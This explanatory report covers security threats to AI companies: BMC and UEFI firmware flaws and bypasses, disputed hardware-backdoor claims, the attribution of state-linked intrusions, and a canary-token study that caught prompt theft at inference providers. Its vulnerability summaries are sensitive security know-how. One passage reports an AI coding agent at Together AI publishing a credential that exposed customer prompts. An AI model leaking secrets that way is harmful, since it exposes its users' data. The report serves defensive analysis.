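Updating a BMC's firmware may not remove malware, because the BMC normally installs its own updates and reports its own firmware version. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, describes malware that faked an upgrade and stayed in place. Making sure the malware is gone may require rewriting the chip with separate equipment or replacing the board.

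### Confirmed attacks, none known to involve AI companies

In 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz found iLOBleed, the malware that faked an upgrade, in the management chips of HPE servers. It had been there since about 2020, according to Moore, and could wipe the server's disks on command. Criminals, including the JungleSec ransomware group in 2018, have also used management chips.

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in BMC firmware written by AMI, which supplies many server makers. The flaw let anyone who could reach an affected BMC over the network take full control without a password. Ars Technica's *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* (2025) says the disclosure included working attack code. AMI released a fix the same month. On 25 June, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities,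 which requires evidence that someone has used it. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says it was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue.

CISA did not identify the attackers or victims. SecurityWeek lists HPE, Asus, Asrock and Lenovo as makers of affected products, and Network World's *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns* reports that HPE patched a system used for AI. There is no public evidence that an AI company was among the victims, though one could have been. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, warns that attackers could use such flaws to disrupt training runs or steal training data, but its warning does not describe an attack it observed.

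In October 2026 Kaspersky described BlackX, malware that loads before Windows. The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) reports that the attackers used it on Central Asian diplomatic networks after gaining administrator access. The malware bypassed Secure Boot, which is meant to let a computer start only approved software. BlackX may not count as compromised hardware, though. Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026) likens it to BlackLotus, an earlier program that was stored on the disk. If BlackX is also stored there, replacing the disk would remove it.

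### What researchers have shown

Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 flaws in AMI firmware that is common in data centres, and built nine working attacks. Once they controlled the baseboard management controller (BMC), they could get into the server's main operating system without a user's password and switch off Secure Boot. They could also read the server's disk, which was unencrypted. On a training server set up the same way, that could include model weights. The DGX H100, one of Nvidia's AI servers, also relies on a BMC. Nvidia worked with AMI to fix the flaws.

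Supermicro, which builds many servers for Nvidia's chips, took three attempts to fix a related problem. Its BMCs check new firmware for Supermicro's digital signature before installing it. Each update contains a table listing which parts of the file the signature covers. Researchers changed the table so that the BMC checked genuine code stored in a spare part of the file, then ran different code from the usual place.

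Supermicro released its first fix in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) showed how to get around it, and *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how the second round of fixes also failed. The third round, in January 2026, seems to have worked. On one of the boards, the altered code ran even with the "root of trust" on. This feature is supposed to stop a BMC from starting with unapproved firmware, but it checked only the first program to run, not the operating system that this program loaded.

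An attacker would first need administrator access to the BMC. In September 2025, CISA recorded no exploitation of one of the Supermicro flaws, according to GCVE (2025), a public database of flaws. Ivanov works for Binarly, which sells tools for finding such flaws, but published working examples that others can test.

CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, found another flaw in Supermicro's BMCs. An attacker with administrator rights could use it to run commands and perhaps compromise the controller permanently. Supermicro disclosed the flaw in June 2026 and said it knew of no malicious use.

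BMCs are supposed to sit on a separate, closed network, which would make all these attacks much harder, but many are reachable from the public internet. Moore's 2026 scan found 83,659 such controllers, after excluding almost 28,000 devices that looked like decoys. The scan did not measure how many had been broken into.

AI found flaws in MONAI Label, and it can find them in firmware too. In one month, Moore's project used 38 billion tokens (the small chunks of text that language models process) to research firmware from 40 makers. It produced 123 confirmed findings. Moore's company, runZero, had disclosed more than a dozen new flaws by August in products from makers including Dell, Lenovo and Huawei, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*.

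The firmware that starts a server's main system has had similar problems. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) quotes an October report of a flaw, rated 9.5 out of 10 for severity, in firmware that most server makers use. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that the two companies' models independently found another flaw, which can be used to bypass Secure Boot. Updates for it were still reaching machines in December.

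### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden chips the size of a grain of rice on Supermicro circuit boards during manufacture. According to the trade publication DCD, the magazine claimed that Amazon found the chips while considering buying Elemental Technologies, a video-processing company that used the boards. Apple supposedly found such a chip too.

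The companies' denials were unusually direct. Bloomberg Businessweek (2018) printed statements from Apple, which said it had "never found malicious chips" in any server, and Amazon, which said it was "untrue" that it had known of any when it bought Elemental. Supermicro said it was unaware of any investigation. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies.

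The attack was at least technically plausible. *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, an analysis on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge University security researchers, explains that the alleged chip was attached to the BMC. From there it could have interfered with the server's startup.

Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021 with *The Long Hack*, which made broader claims about Supermicro products. It described an FBI counterintelligence investigation that began around 2012, in which agents monitored a small group of Supermicro workers (quoted in Schneier, 2021, *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*). Bloomberg cited 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials. But the article also said that nobody had accused Supermicro or its employees of wrongdoing and that the company was not the target of any such investigation.

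Supermicro (2021) called the story "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations". It quoted the NSA as saying the agency "cannot confirm" that the incident ever occurred, which is weaker than a denial. SecurityInformed published Supermicro's statement that it had never found a malicious chip, even after hiring an outside firm.

If the 2021 account is right, the FBI was suspicious enough to obtain surveillance warrants, but that wouldn't show that anyone had put chips on the boards. The 2018 story remains unproven, and its biggest problem is that nobody has publicly produced an altered board, although many people would have liked to find one. Even if the story were true, it concerned a video-processing company and large technology firms, not an AI start-up.

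### China's allegation about Nvidia

American and Chinese officials both worry about hardware that the other country makes or designs. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor" security risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely.

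Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or "kill switches" and argued that adding them would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. The regulator did not publish technical evidence with its allegation. A proposal to require tracking in future chips doesn't show that existing ones can be tracked, let alone controlled from abroad. Both sides also had interests at stake, since Washington had just agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to rely less on American chips.

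Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips to catch smuggling to China. A tracker in a shipment is very different from a backdoor in a chip, but the report did little to ease Chinese buyers' suspicions.

### What changes when a company rents

The roof-counting company rents its servers, so it never has to judge whether a second-hand machine is safe or remember to update a BMC. A good cloud provider will do both better than ten people could. CoreWeave employs people to attack its own equipment, and they found the Supermicro flaw.

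But the company can't open the machine, read its chips or see the BMC's logs. It may not even know who made the server. It also depends on the provider's overall security. Attackers got into Fireworks AI through an outside cloud provider, though there is no sign that they tampered with hardware.

A company that rents a whole physical server, known as "bare metal", is at risk from the server's earlier customers. Each customer has full control of the operating system, which on many servers is enough to reach the BMC. In 2019 Eclypsium demonstrated an attack called Cloudborne, in which malicious BMC firmware stays on a rented server when it passes to the next customer. A state-linked group could in principle rent AI servers, infect them and hand them back. It would have little control over who rented them next, so the method would better suit a group targeting AI companies in general than one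 targeting a particular start-up.

Other customers pose a greater risk when they share a machine at the same time. An attacker who broke out of a container, as the Nvidia flaw could have allowed, might then try to alter the firmware they all rely on.

### What inspection and attestation can establish

Physical inspection works best for finding something that shouldn't be there. An inspector can compare a circuit board with its design files or X-ray it, and can read firmware directly from a chip without relying on what the server's baseboard management controller reports. A backdoor inside a processor with billions of transistors is much harder to find. Inspecting only a small sample can also miss altered servers. If three servers in a delivery of 1,000 have an extra component and an inspector picks ten at random, the chance of picking at least one of the three is about 3 per cent.

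A customer who can't visit the data centre can ask for hardware attestation, a signed report of what a machine is running. As the server starts, a protected part of the hardware records a fingerprint of each piece of firmware and software it is set up to measure. The customer sends a random number, and the hardware returns the fingerprints and that number, signed with a secret key. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as new. The customer can withhold the key that decrypts the model weights unless the fingerprints match the approved versions.

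Attestation gives good evidence that nobody has replaced the measured software, but it doesn't cover anything else. A report on the main processor may leave out the BMC. A report limited to the first program to start would have missed the altered code in Ivanov's test, and a server running AMI's genuine but flawed firmware would have passed. Attestation also requires trust in the hardware maker. It couldn't settle the H20 dispute, because a buyer who suspects Nvidia of hiding a backdoor has no reason to trust a report signed with Nvidia's keys.

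Someone with physical access may be able to forge the report. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which they connected a cheap device to a server's memory and extracted the signing keys. A technician at the data centre could do this, though not a remote hacker. The most capable states might well recruit such a technician, and the highest level of RAND's scale for protecting model weights is meant to withstand those states. Specialists consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth among AI security priorities.

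## Who was responsible, and was AI what they were after?

Investigators can often establish only part of who was responsible for an intrusion. They may show that the same people carried out two intrusions without knowing where those people live, or that a group works from China without knowing whether the government gives it orders. Identifying the hackers also doesn't establish that they were after AI, because a government's hackers might break into an AI company to steal cryptocurrency or to reach its customers.

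### The clues investigators use

Malware is often the best starting point for identifying the hackers, because they improve their programs and the new versions keep traces of the old ones. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) compares the Axios trojan with an older one that Google had already tied to UNC1069. The new trojan could do more, but both contacted their servers in the same way, used the same uncommon browser label and put further malware in the same temporary folders.

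Malware that anyone can get is much weaker evidence. SweetSpecter's trojan was a variant of the years-old Gh0st RAT, and Proofpoint noted that one of the other files had already appeared in different attacks. Artex, an AI hacking tool, is a more recent example. Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026) reports that a Chinese engineer released it for defenders in the summer of 2026 and that hackers adapted it. The engineer took the code down in October, but copies still circulate. Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon* (2026) reports that Chinese and North Korean state groups both use Artex, so finding it on a network is little help in telling them apart. US officials nevertheless believe that hackers tied to China most likely used it against CIA and FBI systems, and they have grown more confident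 since November, presumably because they have other evidence.

Hackers also reuse servers. Google found that someone had connected to the Axios attackers' server through a VPN server that UNC1069 had used before. (A VPN relays its customers' traffic to hide where they are.) Microsoft (2026) noted that the attackers' server belonged to Hostwinds, a hosting company that Sapphire Sleet often uses. But VPN and hosting companies have many customers, and a server that one group gives up may go to somebody else. Two attacks are probably connected if they used the same server in the same week, but sharing only a hosting company is weaker evidence of a connection.

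Attackers' working habits can also link attacks. The malware in both the Axios and Mastra attacks identified itself as Internet Explorer 8, a 2009 browser, when it contacted the attackers' servers. On Windows, both could also restart through an entry with the same name, disguised as a Microsoft update. But Google and Microsoft had published these details of the Axios attack by 1 April, eleven weeks before the Mastra attack, so another group could have copied them.

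Language was the main clue to SweetSpecter's origin. Cisco's Talos researchers thought Chinese speakers operated the malware, and Proofpoint found the same language traces in the group's earlier campaigns. Speaking Chinese does not tie the operators to the Chinese government, though, and hackers can plant words from a language they don't normally use. Language models also make it easy to write a convincing email in almost any language, so fluency is now weak evidence of who sent a message.

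Proofpoint based its attribution of TA419 on malware, servers and the choice of targets, according to a Reuters story republished by ChinaTechNews.com (2026). The targets matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, but many other governments would also like to read the email of American experts on export controls. The choice of targets is therefore better evidence alongside the malware and servers than on its own.

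Governments can intercept messages, seize servers and arrest people, which gives them evidence that security companies lack, but they often keep it secret. The American and Canadian agencies that blamed Chinese state hackers for BRICKSTORM, for example, may know more than they published, but outsiders can't check. Criminal cases make more evidence public. The guilty pleas in the scheme that reached the Californian defence contractor are the strongest evidence in any of the main cases, although they don't identify the person who copied the contractor's files.

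### What "high confidence" means

In American intelligence reports, a confidence level describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgement. "High confidence" means that the evidence is good and comes from several sources, or from a very reliable one. It doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, and a high-confidence judgement can be wrong. Security companies have adopted these terms but have no common standard, so two companies may rate the same evidence differently.

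CrowdStrike's *STARDUST CHOLLIMA likely compromises Axios npm package* attributes the Axios attack to Stardust Chollima with moderate confidence and gives unusually clear reasons for that level. The malware was an updated version of a program that CrowdStrike had seen only this group use, and it reused function names from that program. The attackers' server also gave the same automatic response to connections as two others. One was a known Stardust Chollima server. The other had controlled malware in May 2025 for Famous Chollima, the group behind many of the fake employees.

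CrowdStrike said that this overlap ruled out a higher level of confidence. Famous Chollima could have carried out the attack, but the malware was more advanced than its usual tools. Both candidates are North Korean, so the company was unsure which group was responsible but had little doubt about the country.

The server that gave CrowdStrike reason for doubt also appears in Google's report, where Larsen and colleagues list it as suspected UNC1069 infrastructure. Both companies may be right, since CrowdStrike says that North Korean groups often share servers. CrowdStrike's *LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA Evolves into Three Adversaries* describes how the company re-examined its old cases and concluded that one supposed group had become three, which still shared tools and servers. An attribution to "North Korea" is therefore likely to last longer than an attribution to a particular group.

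Microsoft attributed the Mastra attack to Sapphire Sleet with high confidence on 19 June, two days after the hackers poisoned the packages. Its main evidence was what the hackers did after getting in. On the most valuable machines, they installed a backdoor that Sapphire Sleet had used in earlier campaigns, and they controlled it from servers the group had also used before. This is stronger evidence than a similar plan of attack, which anyone could have copied after reading about the Axios attack. But outsiders can't check much of it, because most of the records of those earlier campaigns are Microsoft's own.

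### How firmly SweetSpecter is tied to China

The case that SweetSpecter was Chinese strengthened less between May and October 2024 than it seems to have. In May, Proofpoint had reasonable evidence that one group was behind several campaigns. Part of that evidence was a new control server that had briefly shared a host with an older one. Proofpoint's evidence that the operators spoke Chinese was thinner. It did not claim high confidence that the campaign served a particular state objective, and it kept the provisional "UNK" label.

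In October, OpenAI called the group a "suspected China-based adversary" and cited an assessment by "a credible source" that it did not name. If the source was Proofpoint, which supplied the picture of the email, OpenAI was partly repeating the earlier finding. OpenAI also had its own evidence, the ChatGPT accounts that shared infrastructure with the campaign. That evidence connects the accounts to the hackers but does not show that the hackers worked for a government. "China-based" also only describes where the hackers work, so it could apply to a state contractor, an intelligence officer or a freelance thief.

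### Who stole the Axios login

Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike all attributed the Axios attack to what is probably the same North Korean group. They examined the same malware and server, so their conclusions are not fully independent. But each company compared this evidence with its own records of past attacks, and it would be surprising if all three sets of records were misleading in the same way. Even so, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told The Hacker News (2026) that the group was a "suspected" North Korean one.

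For about a week it was unclear how the group had obtained the right to publish Axios. *North Korean hackers implicated in major supply chain attack*, a first-day report by the unrelated news outlet Axios, described the route into the maintainer's account as unknown. The criminal group TeamPCP was an obvious suspect because it had just stolen many developers' credentials through Trivy and LiteLLM. Hartman (2026) explained on 1 April, in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, that the Axios hackers had used a long-lived publishing token of the kind TeamPCP's malware collected. Credentials had also been circulating on a criminal forum with about 300,000 users. Analysts were already confident that someone other than TeamPCP had carried out the attack, but TeamPCP might have supplied the token.

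In an account that Solar Designer quoted on 8 April, the maintainer Jason Saayman wrote that the trojan he installed during the fake Teams meeting gave the hackers his npm credentials. They therefore did not need to buy or borrow a token from criminals.

Saayman also noticed that the deception resembled one that Google had described in February in *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026), a report on the intrusion at a financial technology company. Larsen, who called the methods "strikingly consistent", helped write Google's attribution and so is not a neutral judge. A copycat could also have read the February report. But Google had named UNC1069 on 31 March from the malware and servers, before it knew how the hackers had deceived Saayman, so his account was new evidence consistent with that attribution.

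### China's denials

The Chinese government has long denied carrying out cyberespionage, and its embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters about TA419. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) cites CNN as noting that China has repeatedly rejected American accusations of hacking. The embassy rejected the allegations about the CIA and FBI, according to *China-linked hackers suspected of ARTEX AI-assisted breaches of CIA platform* (Bureau of AI, 2026).

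A government would deny these attacks whether or not it had ordered them, so the denials barely change how likely the accusations are to be true. It matters more that no published evidence in the SweetSpecter and TA419 cases identifies a person, an office or an order. The evidence makes a Chinese state connection plausible for SweetSpecter and rather likely for TA419, whose choice of targets points more clearly to one.

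### When hackers want AI, and when they want something else

SweetSpecter is the best public example of suspected state-linked hackers who wanted an AI company's knowledge. Proofpoint thought the group was probably after non-public information about generative AI. OpenAI says earlier reports described the group as focusing on political entities in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. The hackers also asked ChatGPT how to exploit a well-known car maker's systems, so OpenAI may have been one assignment among many. They might also have wanted ChatGPT users' conversations, or to find out what OpenAI knew about the hackers' own accounts, but there is no direct evidence for either.

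TA419 wanted to know about AI policy. Stan writes that TA419's choice of targets showed an interest in how the United States makes policy "rather than a desire to steal technology". That is stronger than Proofpoint's own wording, "rather than technology theft alone", which allows that TA419 may have wanted to steal technology too.

The Mastra malware looked for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, but Microsoft does not describe it searching for model weights or training code. Microsoft says that Sapphire Sleet mainly wants to steal cryptocurrency, and that the technology it seeks relates to cryptocurrency trading and blockchains. The hackers may have picked Mastra because its packages were popular and they could obtain a publishing token. People who build AI agents also seem more likely than most to own cryptocurrency, but that is a guess.

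*North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI blames North Korean hackers for stealing more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. That is about four times the Bybit theft. Hackers would struggle to find a buyer who would pay anything like that for a start-up's model.

CrowdStrike said the intended targets of the Axios attack were unclear and the motive was "probably" money. The trojan could list the files in any folder with their sizes, which would help someone find model weights, but this is an ordinary feature of such malware. At OpenAI, the most useful thing the trojan could have reached was the material for signing Mac apps. The hackers could have used it to steal from cryptocurrency owners by sending them malware disguised as ChatGPT.

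Hackers can use AI products in the same way. North Korean hackers changed the settings of Claude Code in attacks on cryptocurrency organisations, as *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) also reports. Other hackers want to use AI without stealing the technology. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes hackers taking AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", which means running paid models on someone else's account.

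A group's usual motive is still only a guide to what it wanted in a particular attack. TraderTraitor, another North Korean group, normally goes after cryptocurrency. SentinelOne's *Don't Call Us, We'll Call Your APIs* (2026) reports that the group's backdoors were on the Mac of an engineer who maintained systems at an IT services company with no connection to cryptocurrency trading. The group may have been targeting the company's customers, or it may have had a different assignment.

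Motives can also change after a break-in. If the Mastra malware had infected a laptop at the roof-counting company, the hackers might have found no cryptocurrency wallets on it and lost interest. Once the company won its defence contract, the same access could have become useful to North Korean intelligence.

The table compares the main cases, including one criminal attack.

| Case | Attacker named, and by whom | Confidence | Access achieved | Apparent aim | Still unknown |
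|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails to OpenAI, May 2024 | SweetSpecter: Chinese-speaking (Proofpoint), "suspected China-based" (OpenAI) | Not high for a state objective | None known | Information about generative AI | Who directed the group; what happened to emails sent to personal addresses |
| Californian defence contractor, 2024 | North Korean IT worker scheme (US Department of Justice) | Two guilty pleas to related crimes | A company laptop and files; theft of export-controlled data | Salaries, and perhaps technology | Who took the data; whether it concerned AI |
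| LiteLLM, March 2026 | TeamPCP, a criminal group (Larsen and colleagues) | No level given | Malware on users' machines; a related incident at Mercor | Credentials and extortion | How Lapsus$ got the Mercor data it claimed to have |
| Axios, March 2026 | UNC1069 (Larsen and colleagues); Sapphire Sleet (Microsoft); Stardust Chollima (CrowdStrike) | Moderate at CrowdStrike; no level from the others | Malware ran in OpenAI's app-signing job | Probably money | Whether the hackers knew they had reached OpenAI |
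| Mastra, June 2026 | Sapphire Sleet (Microsoft) | High | Full control of at least some machines | Probably cryptocurrency | Who owned the machines; what the hackers took |
| AI policy experts, July 2026 | TA419, aligned with China (Proofpoint, in ChinaTechNews.com) | No level reported | No confirmed account takeover | US policy on AI | Whether anyone entered a password |
| Claude Code settings, reported November 2026 | Midnight Neptune (Google, in Reddy) | "Suspected" | Internal code repositories at cryptocurrency organisations | Probably money | The victims and their losses |

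## How common are these intrusions, and how many go unseen?

Nobody knows how many AI start-ups state-linked hackers have broken into. Calculating a rate would require the number of start-ups they broke into in a given year and the total number they could have broken into, and nobody seems to have published either. The published figures count other things, such as attacks on the whole technology sector or attempts against decoy servers. The closest anyone has come to measuring unseen break-ins is a 2026 study of companies that run AI models for others, which found three victims that did not know they had been hacked.

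### What CrowdStrike's percentages count

China-linked groups carried out 58.5 per cent of the state-sponsored targeted intrusions that CrowdStrike saw against technology companies between April 2025 and March 2026. TechInformed gives the other shares as 22 per cent for North Korea, 14.6 per cent for Iran and 4.9 per cent for Russia. These are shares of the intrusions that CrowdStrike had already tied to a state, so they don't measure how likely a start-up is to be a victim. Without the Iranian intrusions, for example, China's share would have been about 69 per cent even though the number of Chinese intrusions was the same.

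CrowdStrike's announcement doesn't give the number of cases. The percentages would fit a total as small as 41 (24 Chinese, 9 North Korean, 6 Iranian and 2 Russian) or much larger. If there were only 41 cases, discovering one more Chinese intrusion would raise China's share by about a percentage point.

The breakdown also leaves out Famous Chollima, the North Korean group behind many of the fake employees, because CrowdStrike thought its many operations would skew the data. This explains how China can have 58 per cent of one total while Famous Chollima has 47 per cent of another. If both figures counted the same kind of intrusion, including Famous Chollima would cut China's share to about 31 per cent and raise North Korea's to about 59 per cent. This calculation is rough because CrowdStrike calls one kind "targeted" and the other "interactive", but excluding the group clearly affects which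 country comes first.

In the first quarter of 2026, the technology sector accounted for 20 per cent of the interactive intrusions CrowdStrike observed, more than any other sector. Hackers may prefer technology companies, or the figure may partly reflect how many of them are CrowdStrike customers. CrowdStrike's definition of the sector covers computer hardware, semiconductors, software, and IT services and consulting. It includes both a chipmaker with 50,000 employees and the roof-counting company, but there is no separate figure for AI companies or small ones. An attack on a ten-person start-up would not be counted if the company neither used CrowdStrike's products nor called it in afterwards.

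CrowdStrike presents Chinese espionage against the sector as an attempt to get AI that China can't build fast enough itself. This is a judgement about motive, and its announcement doesn't name an AI company that lost anything to a Chinese group.

Decoys produce much bigger numbers. Techzine's *First large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoy AI systems run by the security company Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. The attackers were criminals who looked for AI systems left open to the internet, checked that they worked and resold access to more than 30 companies' models. One gang with an automated scanner can account for thousands of sessions, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how many start-ups were hacked.

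### Break-ins that companies disclosed in late 2026

Companies' own reports give a better idea of what happens to particular victims. Fireworks AI, the inference provider breached twice in October, links the first breach to a well-known criminal group seeking money. The intruders used Fireworks's internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts.

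It is less clear who was behind the second breach. Greig describes the attackers as cybercriminals, but Claims Journal reports that Fireworks gave no information about who was responsible. Someone familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

NEAR AI, which sells AI services meant to keep users' data private, was broken into on 8 November. According to its *Security Incident Report* (2026), published the next day, the intruder took over one server by exploiting a flaw in SGLang, a free program that runs models and answers requests. The intruder could have seen users' requests as the server processed them, including those in "confidential" mode. NEAR AI uses confidential computing, so even customers who had paid attention to security were exposed.

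Together AI, another inference provider, told customers in *Security event* (2026) that prompts they had sent in June and July had leaked. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that one of the company's AI coding agents had put a credential in a public code repository. The credential gave access to a private store of prompts kept for testing, and somebody downloaded them.

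| Incident | Attacker, by the company's account | Way in | Loss, by the company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI, early October (Greig; Claims Journal) | A well-known criminal group | Misused internal credentials | Account and billing information; for some accounts, secrets, datasets and "incomplete models" |
| Fireworks AI, 24 October (Greig; Claims Journal) | Not named | An outside cloud provider | Internal data, invoices, payment history and datasets |
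| NEAR AI, 8 November (NEAR AI) | Not named | A flaw in SGLang | Names, email addresses and some billing details of about 100 users; chat history, settings and logs from 18 AI agents; two customers' API keys exposed |
| Together AI, announced 21 November (Faisal) | Not named | A credential published by mistake | Samples of customers' prompts to three models |

Three companies that sell tools to software developers also disclosed hacks by 4 November: WorkOS, which handles logins; Northflank, which hosts applications; and Trigger.dev, which runs automated tasks. Arghire groups them with a series of AI-linked breaches in which hackers stole AI access tokens and used AI to speed up their attacks. All three sell to AI developers, among others, but they are AI companies only in a loose sense. Any count of hacked AI start-ups depends on several choices, including whether to count these three.

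In the four incidents in the table, only one company linked its attacker to a known group. A company that doesn't name an attacker may not know who it was, or may be keeping quiet while the police investigate. It would be wrong to count the other three as state attacks, but also wrong to assume they were criminal, because a spy who wanted to read prompts could have used the same flaw in SGLang or the same published credential.

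Even a company that knows about a break-in may take weeks to learn how bad it was. Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October and published the finding about datasets and models on 9 November. On 2 November it told Notion, a customer, about an incident, but it didn't say until 6 November that intruders might have accessed customer data.

### The Dragos study

A company that sends a prompt to an inference provider normally can't tell whether anyone else read it. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test for this. HD Moore, who also scanned the internet for exposed server management chips, is chief research officer at Dragos, which sells industrial security software. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts with bait hidden in them.

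Every prompt contained a unique web link and unique credentials for Amazon's cloud. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net, explains that the credentials belonged to an empty account. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use them, so Dragos only had to wait for someone to try. Security researchers call this kind of bait a canary token.

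A canary token works because nobody can guess it. If Dragos sent a key in only one request to one provider, and someone tried to log in to Amazon with it eight hours later, that person must have got it, directly or through someone else, from the request or from Dragos's own records. A thief who had stolen the records would probably have tried keys sent to many providers, not just a few. The method doesn't rely on the provider's logs, so it works even if the provider hasn't noticed anything wrong.

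At least three providers had intruders. None of them knew until the researchers told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The earliest breach began in mid-July. Dragos thinks the thieves almost certainly also copied real customers' requests, because the providers processed those requests alongside the bait.

In the largest breach, Dragos had planted a couple of hundred keys during a few short periods in late October, each in a single request. The thief got every request sent in those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before they reached a model. The thief must therefore have been copying traffic where it first arrived, not taking it from the model's server.

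The thief tried some of the keys within hours. After logging in, they listed stored files, searched for more passwords, and tried to create keys for Amazon's AI service and to add new users so they could get back in. Someone also used the same rented server to try keys from two of the providers, so one attacker probably got into both.

This behaviour would fit a criminal who wanted to resell access to AI models, but it doesn't identify the attacker. On 1 November the same attacker used Artex, an AI hacking tool, to check that the keys still worked. So many groups have Artex that its use is weak evidence of who the attacker was. Nobody has publicly linked the three breaches to a state.

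Some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention label, which is supposed to mean that the provider doesn't store the prompt after answering it. The label doesn't stop a thief from copying the request on its way in. If the roof-counting company had sent an insurer's question through the provider in late October, the thief could have copied every roof address in it, and neither the company nor the insurer would have seen anything unusual.

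#### Prompts read without a break-in

Dragos also found people reading prompts without hacking anyone. On one marketplace for AI services, sellers offered models at very low prices and logged customers' prompts. One seller, working from a Mac on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in with them.

The study also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the baited prompts sent to its models between July and October, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or Zero Data Retention. Prompts sent to American companies that host the lab's models triggered the same system. Somebody posted one link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

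An opened link is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a used password, because security software often opens links automatically to check whether they are dangerous. The Chinese edition of the anoni.net article, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), reports that the AI developer MiniMax gave this explanation on 24 November, saying its security monitoring had saved links from some requests and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax said it found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to outsiders. Automatic checking doesn't easily explain the link in the Feishu chat, which someone seems to have copied from a stored prompt. But even that prompt had gone to the lab through an ordinary connection, so this may be a breach of a customer's privacy settings, but it isn't an intrusion.

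#### How far the results go

The study is much better evidence than a vendor's percentage because it detected thefts that the victims had missed. Other companies have backed up parts of it. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many inference providers, investigated the findings and stopped using three of them. According to Faisal, the prompts taken from Together AI included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

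Three is a minimum, though, because Dragos could detect a thief only if the thief used a key or opened a link, and some thieves would do neither. The method is best at finding the attackers who are easiest to notice anyway. A criminal who finds a cloud key will usually try it to make money from it. An intelligence officer who wants to know what a defence ministry is asking an AI model can read the prompts, and has little reason to risk discovery by logging in to a stranger's Amazon account.

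It also can't show how common intrusions are at AI start-ups in general. Inference providers handle huge numbers of strangers' secrets, so they may attract more hackers than a company with one model and a few customers. The bait was only in prompts, so it couldn't show whether the intruders had also copied model weights or source code. Many requests also pass through several companies before they reach a model, so a used key can be traced to its prompt but not always to the company that lost it.

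OpenRouter also withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's connection to one model (*Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*, 2026). It included some endpoints only as a precaution, so 125 isn't a count of hacked systems. The three providers OpenRouter dropped may not be the three in which Dragos found intruders. Dragos hasn't named its three, and by 1 December OpenRouter had not named the ones it dropped.

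### Why criminals are easier to count than spies

Many criminals eventually have to reveal their intrusions to find buyers or get paid. A gang that wants a ransom contacts its victim, and may publish the victim's name if the victim doesn't pay. In CrowdStrike's report, extortion gangs named 572 technology organisations on their websites, and other criminals advertised access to 277, though some of these claims may be false.

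Stolen computing power shows up on the victim's bill. Google investigated cases in which criminals ran paid AI models on their victims' accounts, and Greig reports that the charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached a total of $1 million at some organisations. Even a start-up with nobody responsible for security would notice charges that large. It might not notice someone copying its source code once, because copying leaves the original in place and adds almost nothing to the bill.

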